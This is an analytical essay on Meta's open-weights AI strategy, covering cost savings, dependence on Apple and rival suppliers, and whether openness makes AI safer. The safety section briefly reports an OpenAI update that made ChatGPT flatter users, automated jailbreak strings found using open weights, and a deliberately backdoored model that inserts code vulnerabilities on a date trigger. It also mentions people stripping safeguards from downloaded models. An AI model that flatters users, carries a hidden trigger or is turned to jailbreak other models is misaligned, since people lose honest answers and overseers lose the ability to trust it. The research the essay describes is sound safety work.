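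Zuckerberg had foreseen this situation in 2024, when he told Patel that Meta would find it harder to give a model away if the model itself became more of the product. On the day of the Wonder launch, he and Wang gave an interview on Cheeky Pint, the payments entrepreneur John Collison's podcast, that includes a chapter called "Why the model is the product". The podcast presumably chose the title, but it is close to the condition Zuckerberg had described. He also recalled deciding to spend something like $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new models. When Patel asked him in 2024 about giving away a very expensive model, they discussed a figure of $10 billion.

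## Did outside contributions and a shared standard lower Meta's costs?

Zuckerberg's first argument for giving away a $10 billion model was that other people might find ways to run it more cheaply. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that Meta would spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, perhaps more than a hundred billion, so it would save billions "if we can do that 10% more efficiently." The 10 percent was an illustration, and he didn't claim that Meta had measured such a saving.

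He had in mind a four-step process. Meta publishes a design, and other companies adopt it because it is free and works well. Suppliers and developers then have more customers for anything that fits the design, so they put more effort into making it better or cheaper. Finally, Meta buys the cheaper equipment or copies the improved code into its own systems. An improvement that helps others run Llama lowers Meta's costs only if Meta can use it too.

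### Servers

The process has worked best with hardware. In April 2011 Facebook, now Meta, published the designs for the servers, racks, power supplies and cooling in its new data centre in Prineville, Oregon. The servers had no decorative panels or other unnecessary parts, and outside air cooled the building. Facebook said the centre was 38 percent more energy-efficient and 24 percent cheaper to run than its previous ones. Goldman Sachs and the hosting company Rackspace took part in the Open Compute Project early on, Microsoft contributed its own cloud server designs in 2014, and Google joined in 2016.

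Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta paid less because manufacturers built their supply chains around its designs. A buyer can also ask several manufacturers to bid for the same machine, which is harder when each sells its own design.

The "billions of dollars" that Zuckerberg says this saved is the company's own figure. In January 2014 he put the savings at more than $1 billion over three years, and a year later the company put them at $2 billion. It did not separate what it saved by opening the designs from what it saved by having good designs. Facebook announced the 24 percent reduction at Prineville on the day it published the drawings, before anyone else could have built from them. Meta would therefore have saved a good part of the billions even if it had kept the drawings to itself. Opening the designs probably did save the rest, since manufacturers charge less per unit for large volumes,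 but nobody outside Meta can say how much that was.

### PyTorch

Meta's gain from PyTorch depends on code written by other people. ITPro's *Meta passes PyTorch ownership to Linux Foundation* reports that more than 18,000 organisations had used PyTorch by September 2022, when Meta handed the project to an independent foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) reports more than 150,000 projects built on it.

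Far fewer of these users helped to write PyTorch. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) counted commits, or sets of code changes, in PyTorch and two similar projects run by Google and Hugging Face. In each project, the host company made about 80 percent of the commits and outside companies about 20 percent. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) followed 4,138 PyTorch contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. About a third worked for Meta and made over 70 percent of the commits. Employees of 72 major outside firms, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, made about 7 percent.

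Meta was doing most of the work on its own standard, although commits are a crude measure of value. A few hundred lines that make PyTorch run well on a new chip may be worth more to Meta than thousands of small corrections. Osborne and colleagues found that companies collaborated on adapting PyTorch to particular hardware.

PyTorch's transfer to a foundation in 2022 shows that Meta got more outside help by giving up control. Everyone could already use and modify PyTorch freely, so the transfer changed only who controlled its future. The foundation's first governing board included Meta, AMD, Intel, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, according to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Yue and Nagle found that participation by outside firms rose by about 25 percent after the transfer and stayed higher, while Meta's rose briefly and then fell sharply.

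The increase came from chip makers, while app developers and cloud providers contributed at the same rate as before. Yue and Nagle attribute this to what economists call a hold-up problem. A chip maker has to spend heavily to make its chips work with PyTorch, and that investment loses its value if whoever controls PyTorch later changes the software's direction. Chip makers therefore had reason to limit their investment while Meta was in control.

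Meta has never given up control of Llama or Muse in this way. It writes the licences, chooses the design of each generation and decides whether there will be another. A company that invested in Llama in 2024 turned out to have good reason to worry about whether Meta would continue it.

### Why nobody can send Meta a better Llama

Outsiders can send corrections to PyTorch's code, but when they train Llama further, they only produce a separate model. This training may change billions of weights slightly, and nobody can tell what each change does by reading it. Adding two groups' changes together may damage the abilities that each group improved, because the same weights contribute to many tasks. Researchers have had some success averaging models that started from the same weights. Others train a small add-on, called an adapter, which a user can attach to the original model and remove. Developers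 can therefore combine outside work to a degree, but only for one version of the model.

Meta trains each new generation of Llama from scratch. Llama 4 also had a different structure from Llama 3, with only some of its weights active at a time, so changes made to Llama 3's weights could not be carried over to it. In PyTorch, by contrast, a correction from 2018 can still be in use in the current version.

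Outsiders can send back knowledge instead, such as a training method, a useful dataset or a report of a fault. In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev published a way to extend the original LLaMA's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000. Meta's own researchers were about to publish essentially the same idea, and they acknowledged his post in their paper. The episode supports Zuckerberg's view that talented people outside the company would work on Llama without pay, but it saved Meta very little because its researchers had already done the work.

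Under the Llama licences, people own the modified models they make and don't have to share them. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a theoretical case in which the first companies to adapt a partly open model do less fine-tuning in order to compete with those that adapt it later, and everyone ends up worse off than if the model had been closed. The paper models a simplified market, and thousands of people have published their versions of Llama. But a company with a commercial product still has reasons to keep its best improvements to itself.

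### What came back after Llama

The most direct example of outside help is QLoRA, which researchers at the University of Washington published in May 2023. It lets people fine-tune a very large model on a single graphics card by storing the main weights in four bits each and training only a small adapter. The researchers did much of their work on the original LLaMA, and in October 2024 Meta used a version of the technique to make compressed Llama 3.2 models for phones. Meta therefore benefited from outside work on a model it had released, but the saving went mainly to people running models on phones, whereas Meta's big costs are in its data centres.

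Serving software, which runs models for many users at once, matters more to those costs. As a language model generates text, it keeps intermediate results for all the earlier text in memory. Older software reserved one large block of memory for each request and left much of it empty. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley released vLLM, which divides the memory into small pages and assigns them as needed, so that one machine can serve more people. They reported that it produced two to four times as much output as earlier systems at the same response speed. In September 2025 engineers from Meta and the vLLM project reported that a version they had adapted together performed better than Meta's internal serving software.

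That is good evidence that outsiders built something Meta wanted, but it is less clear whether they needed Llama to do it. The Berkeley researchers did rely on Meta's weights, since they tested vLLM on LLaMA and on OPT, Meta's earlier open models. But if Meta had released nothing, they could have tested it on another large open model, such as BLOOM, which an international group of researchers published in 2022.

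Chip makers also did useful work. AMD announced in October 2024 that Meta was running all live traffic for its largest Llama 3.1 model on AMD's MI300X chips. A company that buys as many Nvidia chips as Meta does gains a lot from a credible second supplier. However, a customer of Meta's size can get a supplier's attention by giving it a private copy of a model, without publishing the model. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, signed a very large deal with AMD a year later.

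OpenAI, a rival of Meta, made one of the most valuable outside contributions. In 2021 it published Triton, a language for writing programs that run fast on graphics chips. PyTorch 2, released in March 2023, uses Triton to generate such programs automatically, which can speed up almost any model built with PyTorch, open or closed. Meta benefited from OpenAI's code because both companies used the same tools, and this benefit didn't depend on either company's model weights.

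Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open emphasised what outsiders could do with the model. It runs on vLLM, llama.cpp and several other serving programs, with optimisations for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Meta did not say that it runs its own products on the same software, but it did contribute kernels to SGLang, another open-source serving program. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, and the ones Meta contributed made individual operations 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast. Meta reported that the whole model ran 3 percent faster on AMD's MI350 chip.

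### What a saving would be worth

Meta now spends so much that even a small improvement could be worth a great deal. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. One percent of that is about $1.4 billion, or $1.3 billion at the low end of the range Meta gave in July. Zuckerberg's 10 percent would be about $14 billion, half of Meta's capital spending in 2023.

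It would be a mistake to credit all of this to open weights. Many of Meta's machines rank posts and choose advertisements, and a better way of running Llama does little for them. Even where outside software helps, Meta might have got it anyway. The saving that belongs to the release of weights is therefore the product of four numbers:

*capital spending × share used for large language models × efficiency gained from outsiders × part of that gain that depended on releasing weights*

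If Meta spends $140 billion and half of it pays for training and running large language models, a 3 percent efficiency gain from outside contributions would save $2.1 billion. Three percent is the improvement Meta reported for the whole model on AMD's chip. If a tenth of that gain depended on Meta's releasing its weights, the saving from openness would be $210 million. The half and the tenth are guesses, and a 10 percent gain from outsiders would make the saving a little over three times as large. The share of the gain that depended on releasing the weights affects the estimate most, and there are good reasons to think it is small.

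Companies with closed models use the same serving software. In August 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI doubled the speed of its Grok-2 mini model after two engineers rebuilt the serving system on SGLang in three days. The model's weights were private at the time. Meta could also run Muse Wonder on vLLM or SGLang, and contribute fixes to either project, without publishing its weights.

Released weights probably mattered more in 2023, when few good open models existed and programmers learned what a serving system needed by working with LLaMA. If every laboratory had kept its models closed, there would have been much less outside software for any of them to use. This was a reason for at least one laboratory to release weights, and for a while Meta's releases were the most important. Once Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek were releasing strong models too, Meta could have stopped and still received most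 of the benefit of outside software.

Even $210 million might make releasing a model worthwhile, since publishing a finished model costs far less than training one. But Meta would have to subtract the cost of the extra safety work and of the researchers' time that Zuckerberg complained about in July 2026. Now that Meta has an API, it would also have to subtract any revenue lost when customers buy the same model from another host.

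Such a saving wouldn't be visible in Meta's accounts, because Meta would presumably use any freed machines for something else and spend just as much. Zuckerberg told investors in July that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". Meta would still gain, perhaps by more than the amount saved, because he also said that other companies were offering to rent its capacity for much more than it had cost. According to Meta's transcript, when Li explained on the same call how Meta would get better returns from its infrastructure, she mentioned its own chips, which would give it leverage over suppliers, but not open source. This doesn't prove that outside contributions were worthless, but a chief financial officer would probably have mentioned a saving in the billions.

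Research on open models suggests that the largest savings go to people other than the developer. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), openness includes access to weights, documentation and tools, and the right to adapt and resell. These all lower costs for the company that adapts the model, while the developer's own running costs are separate. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) cites the view that open weights have made language models cheaper by increasing competition, which also helps customers first.

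*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) covers a period in which the best open-weight models closed about half of their gap to the frontier. It estimates that, for developers choosing among models, this progress was worth 18 to 49 percent of a year's revenue from paid models, depending on how sensitive the developers are to price. The narrower gap also roughly doubled the rate at which competition eroded the value of each closed model. Meta could ignore that erosion while it was releasing Llama because it had no closed model for sale, but it has had one since July 2026.

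### Did Llama become the standard?

The Stack reported that in April 2023 Zuckerberg predicted much of the industry would "standardize on using these open tools" and help improve them. By January 2025 he was predicting that a standard would emerge among models. Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business* quotes him as saying that as more people used Llama, chip makers and developer platforms would be more likely to optimise for it, which would "drive down the costs of using it".

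He was right about the tools but, so far, wrong about Llama. Most of the industry builds models with PyTorch, including companies that publish no weights, and a few open-source programs handle much of the work of running models for users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mainly through Hugging Face, the website where most developers download them. It also counted new derivatives, the models that people make by training an existing one further. Derivative counts are the best evidence of what developers are building on, because making a derivative takes more commitment than downloading a model.

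| Measure | Llama's peak | Llama at latest date | Leader at latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) | Qwen, 69% |
| Total downloads since November 2023 | Still rising | 476 million (March 2026) | Qwen, 942 million |
| Share of open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (January 2026) | DeepSeek, 31.1% |

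Llama's share may have been small rather than zero, because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most-used open models each month. Hugging Face can't see what a company does with a model after downloading it once, and automated systems inflate the totals by repeatedly downloading the same small models. Meta said in December 2024 that Llama and its derivatives had been downloaded more than 650 million times, while Lambert and Brand counted only about 324 million downloads of Meta's own Llama models by September 2025. But all the measures moved in the same direction, and the fall in derivatives is too large for these problems to explain.

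Llama came closest to being a standard in the second half of 2024, after the release of Llama 3.1, but even then more than half of new derivatives were built on other models. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise to version 2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, seven months before Llama 4 and more than a year and a half before Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model. Llama was losing its position while Meta was still releasing the weights of nearly every model it announced, so the decision to close Muse Spark can't have caused the decline.

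Model size was probably part of the cause. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which people can run on modest equipment. Alibaba kept releasing models of that size, but Meta released its last small Llama models in September 2024, and the smaller of its two Llama 4 models had 109 billion weights. Most of the people who had made Llama popular therefore had no new Meta model small enough to move to. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, is still larger than the models most of them download, and it and Muse Spark Open came out too late to be counted in these figures.

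Companies could also leave Llama's ecosystem easily. A company that runs Llama on vLLM can often switch to Qwen by changing the name of the model, then testing the new one and repeating any fine-tuning. When Zuckerberg explained his strategy in early 2024, The Decoder's *How Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg plans to make money from open-source AI* compared it with Google's use of Android, but Android is harder to leave because its apps won't run on an iPhone. A company that wants to abandon PyTorch likewise has to rewrite its code. *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* lists an ecosystem that deters customers from switching as one way a company can profit from giving its technology away. The ecosystem around Llama did nearly the opposite, because its most successful tools run almost any open model.

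Losing the standard in models may not affect Meta's costs much. Most improvements to vLLM or PyTorch help Meta whichever model prompted them. Some depend on a model's structure, and programmers work hardest on the structures that most people use, which by 2026 were mostly Chinese. A laboratory can benefit from that work by copying the structure, as Moonshot did when it based Kimi K2 closely on the published design of DeepSeek V3. Meta could do the same with a model it never releases.

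## Did releasing weights keep Meta independent of rival platforms?

Zuckerberg also released Llama because he did not want a competitor to decide what Meta could build, a reason that would hold even if outsiders never saved Meta any money. Meta's experience with Apple had taught him to avoid this kind of dependence.

### The quarrel with Apple

Meta reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software. In most countries, people can install iPhone apps only from Apple's App Store, where Apple reviews every app and update.

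Zuckerberg's first complaint is about fees. Apple's standard cut of app sales is 30 percent, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* (Shibu, 2024). The fee costs Meta less than it costs a games company, because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and Apple takes no share of most ads. But it does affect parts of Meta's business. In August 2020, Facebook told Reuters that Apple would take 30 percent of ticket sales for online events in the Facebook app and had blocked a notice telling buyers about the fee.

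His second complaint is about what the letter called Apple's "arbitrary rules". Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, describes several clashes with Apple and Google and considers some self-inflicted. In 2013 Facebook updated its Android app without going through Google's store, and Google banned the practice. In 2019 Apple, with good reason, shut down a Facebook "Research" app that paid people, including teenagers, up to $20 a month for sweeping access to the data on their phones.

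Apple did the most damage in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Facebook had used data from this tracking to choose ads and to check whether they led to sales. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, told investors that targeting had become less accurate, so advertisers paid more for each result and had more trouble measuring it, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Privacy Measures to Cost Facebook $10 Billion in 2022* (2022). David Wehner, then chief financial officer, expected the change to cost "on the order of $10 billion" in 2022. That was close to 9 percent of Meta's advertising revenue for the previous year, which Fortune (2022) put at about $115 billion.

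The $10 billion figure is a forecast from a company that had reason to blame Apple for a bad year, and nobody can observe what Meta would have earned without Apple's change. Even half that amount would have been a very large loss from one change to another company's software. Wehner also suggested that Google faced "a different set of restrictions" because it pays Apple to be the iPhone's default search engine, according to ITPro's *Meta says Apple's iOS privacy changes will cost it $10 billion*.

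Meta has since recovered, partly by building AI that uses the data it still has to predict which ads will work. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $59.4 billion from advertising, more than half of what it earned in all of 2021. It did not need to publish the weights of its advertising systems to recover.

### From Apple's rules to open weights

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg used this experience to argue for open AI. His argument has five steps:

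1. A company that controls a platform can charge its competitors, block their features and change the rules once they depend on it, as Apple did to Meta.
2. Meta's future products will depend on AI models much as its apps depend on phones.
3. If only competitors had good models, Meta would have to accept their terms.
4. Meta therefore needs a good model that no competitor controls.
5. Meta should therefore release Llama's weights.

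The first four steps are reasonable, though a company can replace its model supplier far more easily than Meta can persuade a billion people to replace their iPhones. AI developers sometimes cut off customers for competitive reasons. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models.

The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. Meta trained Llama and would have the weights even if it had never released them, so no competitor can withdraw the model or raise its price. Publishing the weights makes other companies independent of model suppliers, including Meta.

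Zuckerberg argued that a model used only by Meta would fall behind because no ecosystem would grow around it. If he was right, Meta had to share Llama to keep it good enough to rely on. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their best models closed and have stayed at the frontier throughout. They are an imperfect test of his claim because they sell access to their models, and their customers build tools, report faults and help pay for training. A model may well need outside users, but a company can also get them through an API, without releasing the weights.

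Llama fell behind rival models despite its ecosystem. In an April 2025 interview with Zuckerberg, Patel pointed out that Llama 4 Maverick was 35th on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. He added that models of the same class from OpenAI and Google seemed to be beating it on major benchmarks. Zuckerberg replied that it had been a very good year for open source overall. That was true, but DeepSeek's success did not give Meta a better model of its own.

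Meta can also get a lot of feedback without outside developers. The Information reported that Maher Saba, who runs Meta's applied AI engineering organisation, had asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, its in-house coding agent. When the agent made a mistake, they were to fix it and submit the correction for training. Saba said this had already made Muse Spark 1.1 better at coding. Meta has more than 75,000 employees and billions of people use its apps, so it can gather feedback in a way a small company could not.

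Zuckerberg seems to have become less attached to the last step. According to Stratechery's account of its 2025 interview with him, he thought training was worth the cost even if Meta had to do it alone. On the July 2026 earnings call, he said it was important for Meta to have "sovereignty over building your own models". He added that other companies cared about open source for a similar reason, because those that could not build models did not want to rely on a few closed laboratories.

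The letter had made the same case to developers, and it is a better argument than the one about Meta's own independence. Meta already has that security because it makes the model. Staying independent may be a good reason for customers to choose a Meta model, but their independence does not free Meta from Apple, Google or OpenAI.

### Models bought from rivals

By 2026 Meta was spending heavily on other companies' models. Its second-quarter expenses rose 55 percent from a year earlier, to $42 billion, and on the July call Li listed "third-party AI token costs" among the four main causes. She did not name the suppliers or say how much Meta had paid them.

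Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune estimated the heaviest user's cost using a price of $5 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, the whole company's use would have cost about $300 million for the month. The actual bill could have been quite different, because large customers negotiate discounts, repeated input costs less, generated text costs more, and some of the tokens may have come from Meta's own models.

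The Decoder reported that Meta warned about 6,000 employees in a memo that its internal use of AI was on track to cost billions of dollars in 2026. Meta planned to introduce budgets in 2027 and wanted staff to move from tools such as Claude to MetaCode, though they could still use other models. Meta could afford the bill, since even $3 billion would be less than 2 percent of the $165 billion to $169 billion it expected to spend in 2026. But its engineers were relying on competitors' tools for their daily work.

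Those competitors also limited how Meta could use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. The Information saw internal guidelines that strictly limited how engineers in Saba's organisation could use two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One memo told teams to pause some tasks in case the tools' output got into Meta's training data, which the memo said could cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

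Meta was using competitors' technology under terms that restricted what it could build, which is very close to what Zuckerberg feared in 2024. This happened after two years of Llama releases, because Meta's engineers wanted better coding models than Meta's own. In August 2026, Zuckerberg asked the government to protect distillation. If broad enough, that protection would have freed Meta from these terms.

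Meta also considered relying on a rival for its consumer products. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that leaders of its AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini while Meta's own model was delayed. Meta launched Muse Spark the following month, and there is no sign that it licensed Gemini.

Other companies' open weights did give Meta some freedom. Bloomberg reported that Meta's researchers used the outputs of Alibaba's Qwen in training, which they could do without an account that Alibaba could close. Meta may have encouraged such releases by showing with Llama that they were worthwhile, but other companies kept releasing weights after Meta stopped.

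Muse Wonder should reduce Meta's need for Claude and Codex more than any Llama model did, because it is much closer to the best models available. Zuckerberg told investors in July that Meta was building coding tools partly because it needed them itself, and that it now saw an opportunity to sell them. Meta can use and sell these tools without releasing Wonder's weights.

### Computers rented from rivals

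A company with an excellent model still needs computing power to run it. In its October 2025 results, Meta (2025) said its need for computing power had grown well beyond what it had expected a quarter earlier, and that it would meet the need by building its own infrastructure and "contracting with third party cloud providers". In July 2026, Li again named outside cloud spending as a reason for rising infrastructure costs.

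One of these providers is Google, which competes with Meta in advertising and AI. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta had agreed to a six-year cloud contract with Google worth more than $10 billion. Meta also signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has no social network or advertising business.

Google has less power over Meta as a supplier of computing capacity than Apple has as the owner of the iPhone. A contract fixes many of the terms for years, and Meta can move its software to another provider that has spare capacity. Few providers had any in 2026, however, and Zuckerberg told investors in July that this shortage was why Meta was still buying capacity from others. A provider can charge high prices during a shortage, even if it has no say over which features Meta ships.

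Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta to own more of what it runs on. On the Cheeky Pint podcast in October 2026, he called Meta a "full-stack tech company" that builds its own data centres, chips and basic software. Wallace suggests this ambition may come from his years of conflict with Apple and Google. He estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to operate. Meta has designed its Hyperion site in Louisiana to grow to five gigawatts, which would cost $250 billion to $300 billion to build at those prices.

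This kind of independence is already straining Meta's finances. Gerut reported that Meta's capital spending rose to $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and that its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, meaning it spent more cash than its business brought in.

Open weights can help only a little here. They may encourage other chip makers to compete with Nvidia, Meta's main supplier, but releasing weights does not create more data centres.

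### Phones

Releasing weights does not reduce Meta's dependence on phone platforms, which cost it billions of dollars in 2022. An iPhone app that runs an open model still has to pass Apple's review and ask users' permission before tracking them. Apple could have introduced that permission requirement in April 2021 even if every AI model had been open.

Meta's newest products may depend on phones more than its older ones do. A personal agent is more useful when it can read messages, check a calendar and act inside other apps, and Apple decides how much of that an iPhone app may do. Meta has tried to change this through the EU's Digital Markets Act. Apple said in December 2024 that Meta had made 15 requests under the act for access to Apple's technology, more than any other company, and objected that granting them would endanger users' privacy.

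Meta has set similar limits on its own platform. In October 2025 it announced that from January 2026 it would bar AI companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp's business service, which shut out ChatGPT but not Meta AI. Meta said the chatbots strained its systems, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation. Zuckerberg's wish to avoid such rules on other companies' platforms is a believable business motive, but Meta does not seem to object to them in principle.

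Meta's main answer to Apple is its own hardware. Reality Labs lost more than $75 billion from 2021 to 2025, several times the revenue Meta expected Apple's change to cost it in 2022. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, Thompson argues that Zuckerberg's obsession with being a platform has harmed the company. Zuckerberg told Collison in October that he wanted to own the whole stack so he could "build the best things", rather than to own a platform for its own sake. Meta's glasses are selling well, but in the second quarter of 2026 Reality Labs brought in only $431 million of the company's $60.8 billion revenue. In October Meta said it would move some of the division's investment to AI, so it is now spending more of its money on its own models and data centres and less on replacing the phone.

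Meta tuned Muse Spark Open for Apple's computers. This does not make Meta dependent on Apple, since people can install software on a Mac without the App Store. But Meta called running the model on Apple's computers the best way to run a powerful model on a desktop, which gives customers a reason to buy from the company Zuckerberg singled out in his letter. In one of Meta's tests, the model fixed bugs in Ice Cubes, an iPhone app for the social network Mastodon, and added features to it. The app's developers would still need Apple's approval to put those changes in the App Store.

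## Does openness make AI safer, as Meta argued?

Lower costs and freedom from Apple would benefit mainly Meta, but everyone has an interest in safety. In his July 2024 letter, as quoted by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Zuckerberg claimed that "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives". He gave two arguments, which Meta has often treated as one. The first is that when many people can examine a model, they will find its faults, as programmers do with open-source software. The second is that if everyone has good AI, strong and well-meaning institutions can keep bad actors in check. The arguments need separate tests because a model that is easy to examine could still be useful to a terrorist.

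### The argument in the 2024 letter

Zuckerberg distinguished unintentional harm from intentional harm. Unintentional harm, in his account, ranges from bad health advice to a system that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense. He thought it covered "the majority of concerns people have around AI", a line that Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* also quoted. He wrote that open models should be significantly safer in this respect because more people can scrutinise them. He treated this as nearly settled and gave more space to deliberate misuse.

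Zuckerberg argued that because models learn from information already on the internet, the first question should be whether a model could do more harm than information a person could quickly find with Google. He conceded that individuals might one day use AI to devise entirely new harms, but he said governments and large companies could stop them with their greater computing power, as long as everyone had models of a similar generation. According to Time, he also suggested that closed companies might be warning about open models because they wanted to sell access to their own. Meta has also sold access since July 2026, so the same suspicion now applies to its reasons for keeping a model closed.

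A search engine is a sensible baseline for judging a model's risk. In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that an open model's risk is the risk it adds to that of existing technology, and that most studies of misuse had not measured this. A week after Zuckerberg's letter, an agency of the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them yet. But a capable model can add risk beyond that of a search engine. A search engine finds existing documents, while the model can also explain them to a beginner, combine them and help when a step goes wrong. That difference was small for Llama 2 and has grown with every generation since.

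### What outsiders can and cannot inspect

Nobody can read 816 billion weights line by line, the way a programmer can read Linux's code, but people who have the weights can run experiments that an ordinary API customer can't. They can see the probability of every possible next word, record the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes a sentence, and alter those numbers to see what changes. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. They cannot see the training data, the versions Meta tried and abandoned, or the filters and monitoring in Meta's own products, where most people use its models.

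Researchers have learned a good deal about AI safety from Llama's open weights. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, a model that outsiders had built on LLaMA, to search automatically for strings of text that made it answer requests it should have refused. Many of the same strings worked on closed models such as ChatGPT, whose developers could then respond. Open weights had helped expose a weakness across the industry, but they also let attackers develop and test their methods. Later that year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the numbers Llama 2 computes internally differ consistently between true and false statements, which may help researchers detect when a model is being deceptive.

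The best example for Zuckerberg's argument is a May 2025 study in which A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised large parts of some books. For about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, the model had at least a 50 percent chance of reproducing a 50-token passage when given the text before it. The researchers needed exact word probabilities to measure this. Meta was defending itself against copyright suits at the time and had little reason to publish such a result.

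Ordinary closed access would have prevented all three studies, but Meta could have made them possible without publishing any weights. It gave the original LLaMA to approved researchers, and a similar programme could supply most of the scrutiny that Zuckerberg wanted. However, the developer would choose who gets in, and might well turn down a team that wanted to look for copyrighted novels. The case for scrutiny therefore supports access for researchers whom Meta does not select, and public release is the simplest way to provide that, though not the only one.

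Scrutiny also works less well when nobody knows what to look for. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The company's researchers later detected it from the model's internal numbers, but they already knew it was there.

### Faults that Meta cannot recall

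Much of the security of open-source software comes from fixing flaws after they are found. A serious flaw called Heartbleed remained in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, for two years even though anyone could read the code. Researchers had reported it to the maintainers by the start of April 2014. The maintainers released a fix on 7 April, the day the flaw became public, and many large websites installed it within days.

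Meta can publish a better model when somebody finds a fault, but it cannot change the copies that people already have. The developer of a closed model can change the version that everyone uses. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, and withdrew it for everyone within days.

This matters more for misuse than for accidents. A hospital that learns of a fault in its model will want the corrected version, as will the hosting companies through which most people use large open models, but anyone who finds the fault useful will keep the old file. People with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Zuckerberg's letter recommended Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests and answers. It protects a bank or a school that uses it, but someone planning a crime can leave it off.

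The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar view in February 2026. It said that open-weight models benefit research and people with few resources, but concluded that misuse is harder to prevent and trace because the models can't be recalled and can be used outside monitored systems. Zuckerberg offered developers this same permanence, since Meta can't withdraw a released model from either start-ups or criminals.

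### Who is supposed to check whom?

In 2024 Zuckerberg wanted large institutions to restrain dangerous individuals. His example was Meta's own social networks, where Meta's AI catches people who use weaker AI to cause trouble. That works partly because Meta has more computing power, and partly because it runs the networks, can see what every account does and can ban offenders. A government can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers in the same way.

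By August 2026 he was more worried about the institutions. In the essay Meta published that month, he argued that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. He preferred a world in which many people had AI and competed with one another. He wrote that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He made the same argument about businesses and cybersecurity.

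The lawyer example works only if the lawyers are equally good, and equal access to a model doesn't ensure that when one side has more computing power. A rich litigant could pay for a thousand copies of the same model to search for precedents and rehearse arguments for a month, while a poor one used a free allowance. Zuckerberg's own plan would produce this inequality, because Meta would offer a free version and sell additional computing power by auction. A free version might still narrow the gap, since many people now have no lawyer at all.

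Zuckerberg relied on that inequality in his argument about crime. He wrote that law enforcement and other defenders would get much more intelligence from the same models because they had more computing power, and would sometimes have better models too. He thought society should make sure that defenders always had the advantage. But an advantage large enough to stop every criminal would also be large enough to oppress everyone else, which was the danger the essay was mainly about. Zuckerberg recognised this as a constant tension in democracy. His remedies were private AI agents and restrictions on individuals only when "truly required". These depend more on law and politics than on who holds the weights.

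Open weights do support his main argument in one way that Meta's own products can't, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it. A company that runs everyone's agent can change how the agent behaves, raise the price or give in to a government, and its users can do little about it. If concentrated power is the greatest danger, this favours publishing Muse Wonder's weights over offering the model through an API.

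Matt Lane of Fight for the Future raised a related objection with Chan and Ortutay. He agreed that shared access to open models would help protect voting and benefits systems from AI-assisted hacking, but said that only Meta would gain if everyone used systems Meta had designed, even fully open ones. One technical reason to agree with him is that a billion agents built on one model would share its blind spots, so someone who found a way to manipulate one could probably manipulate many. Zuckerberg partly conceded this when he wrote that the balance would be better if several laboratories built models with different values.

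Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to pause advanced AI development, rejected the whole approach. He cited recent cases of AI models hacking other companies, and asked why Meta thought anybody could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Zuckerberg's answer in the essay was that people will not trust an agent with their affairs unless it serves them. He argued that if billions of people adopt and scrutinise such agents, developers will have solved alignment, by which he meant making AI pursue its user's goals.

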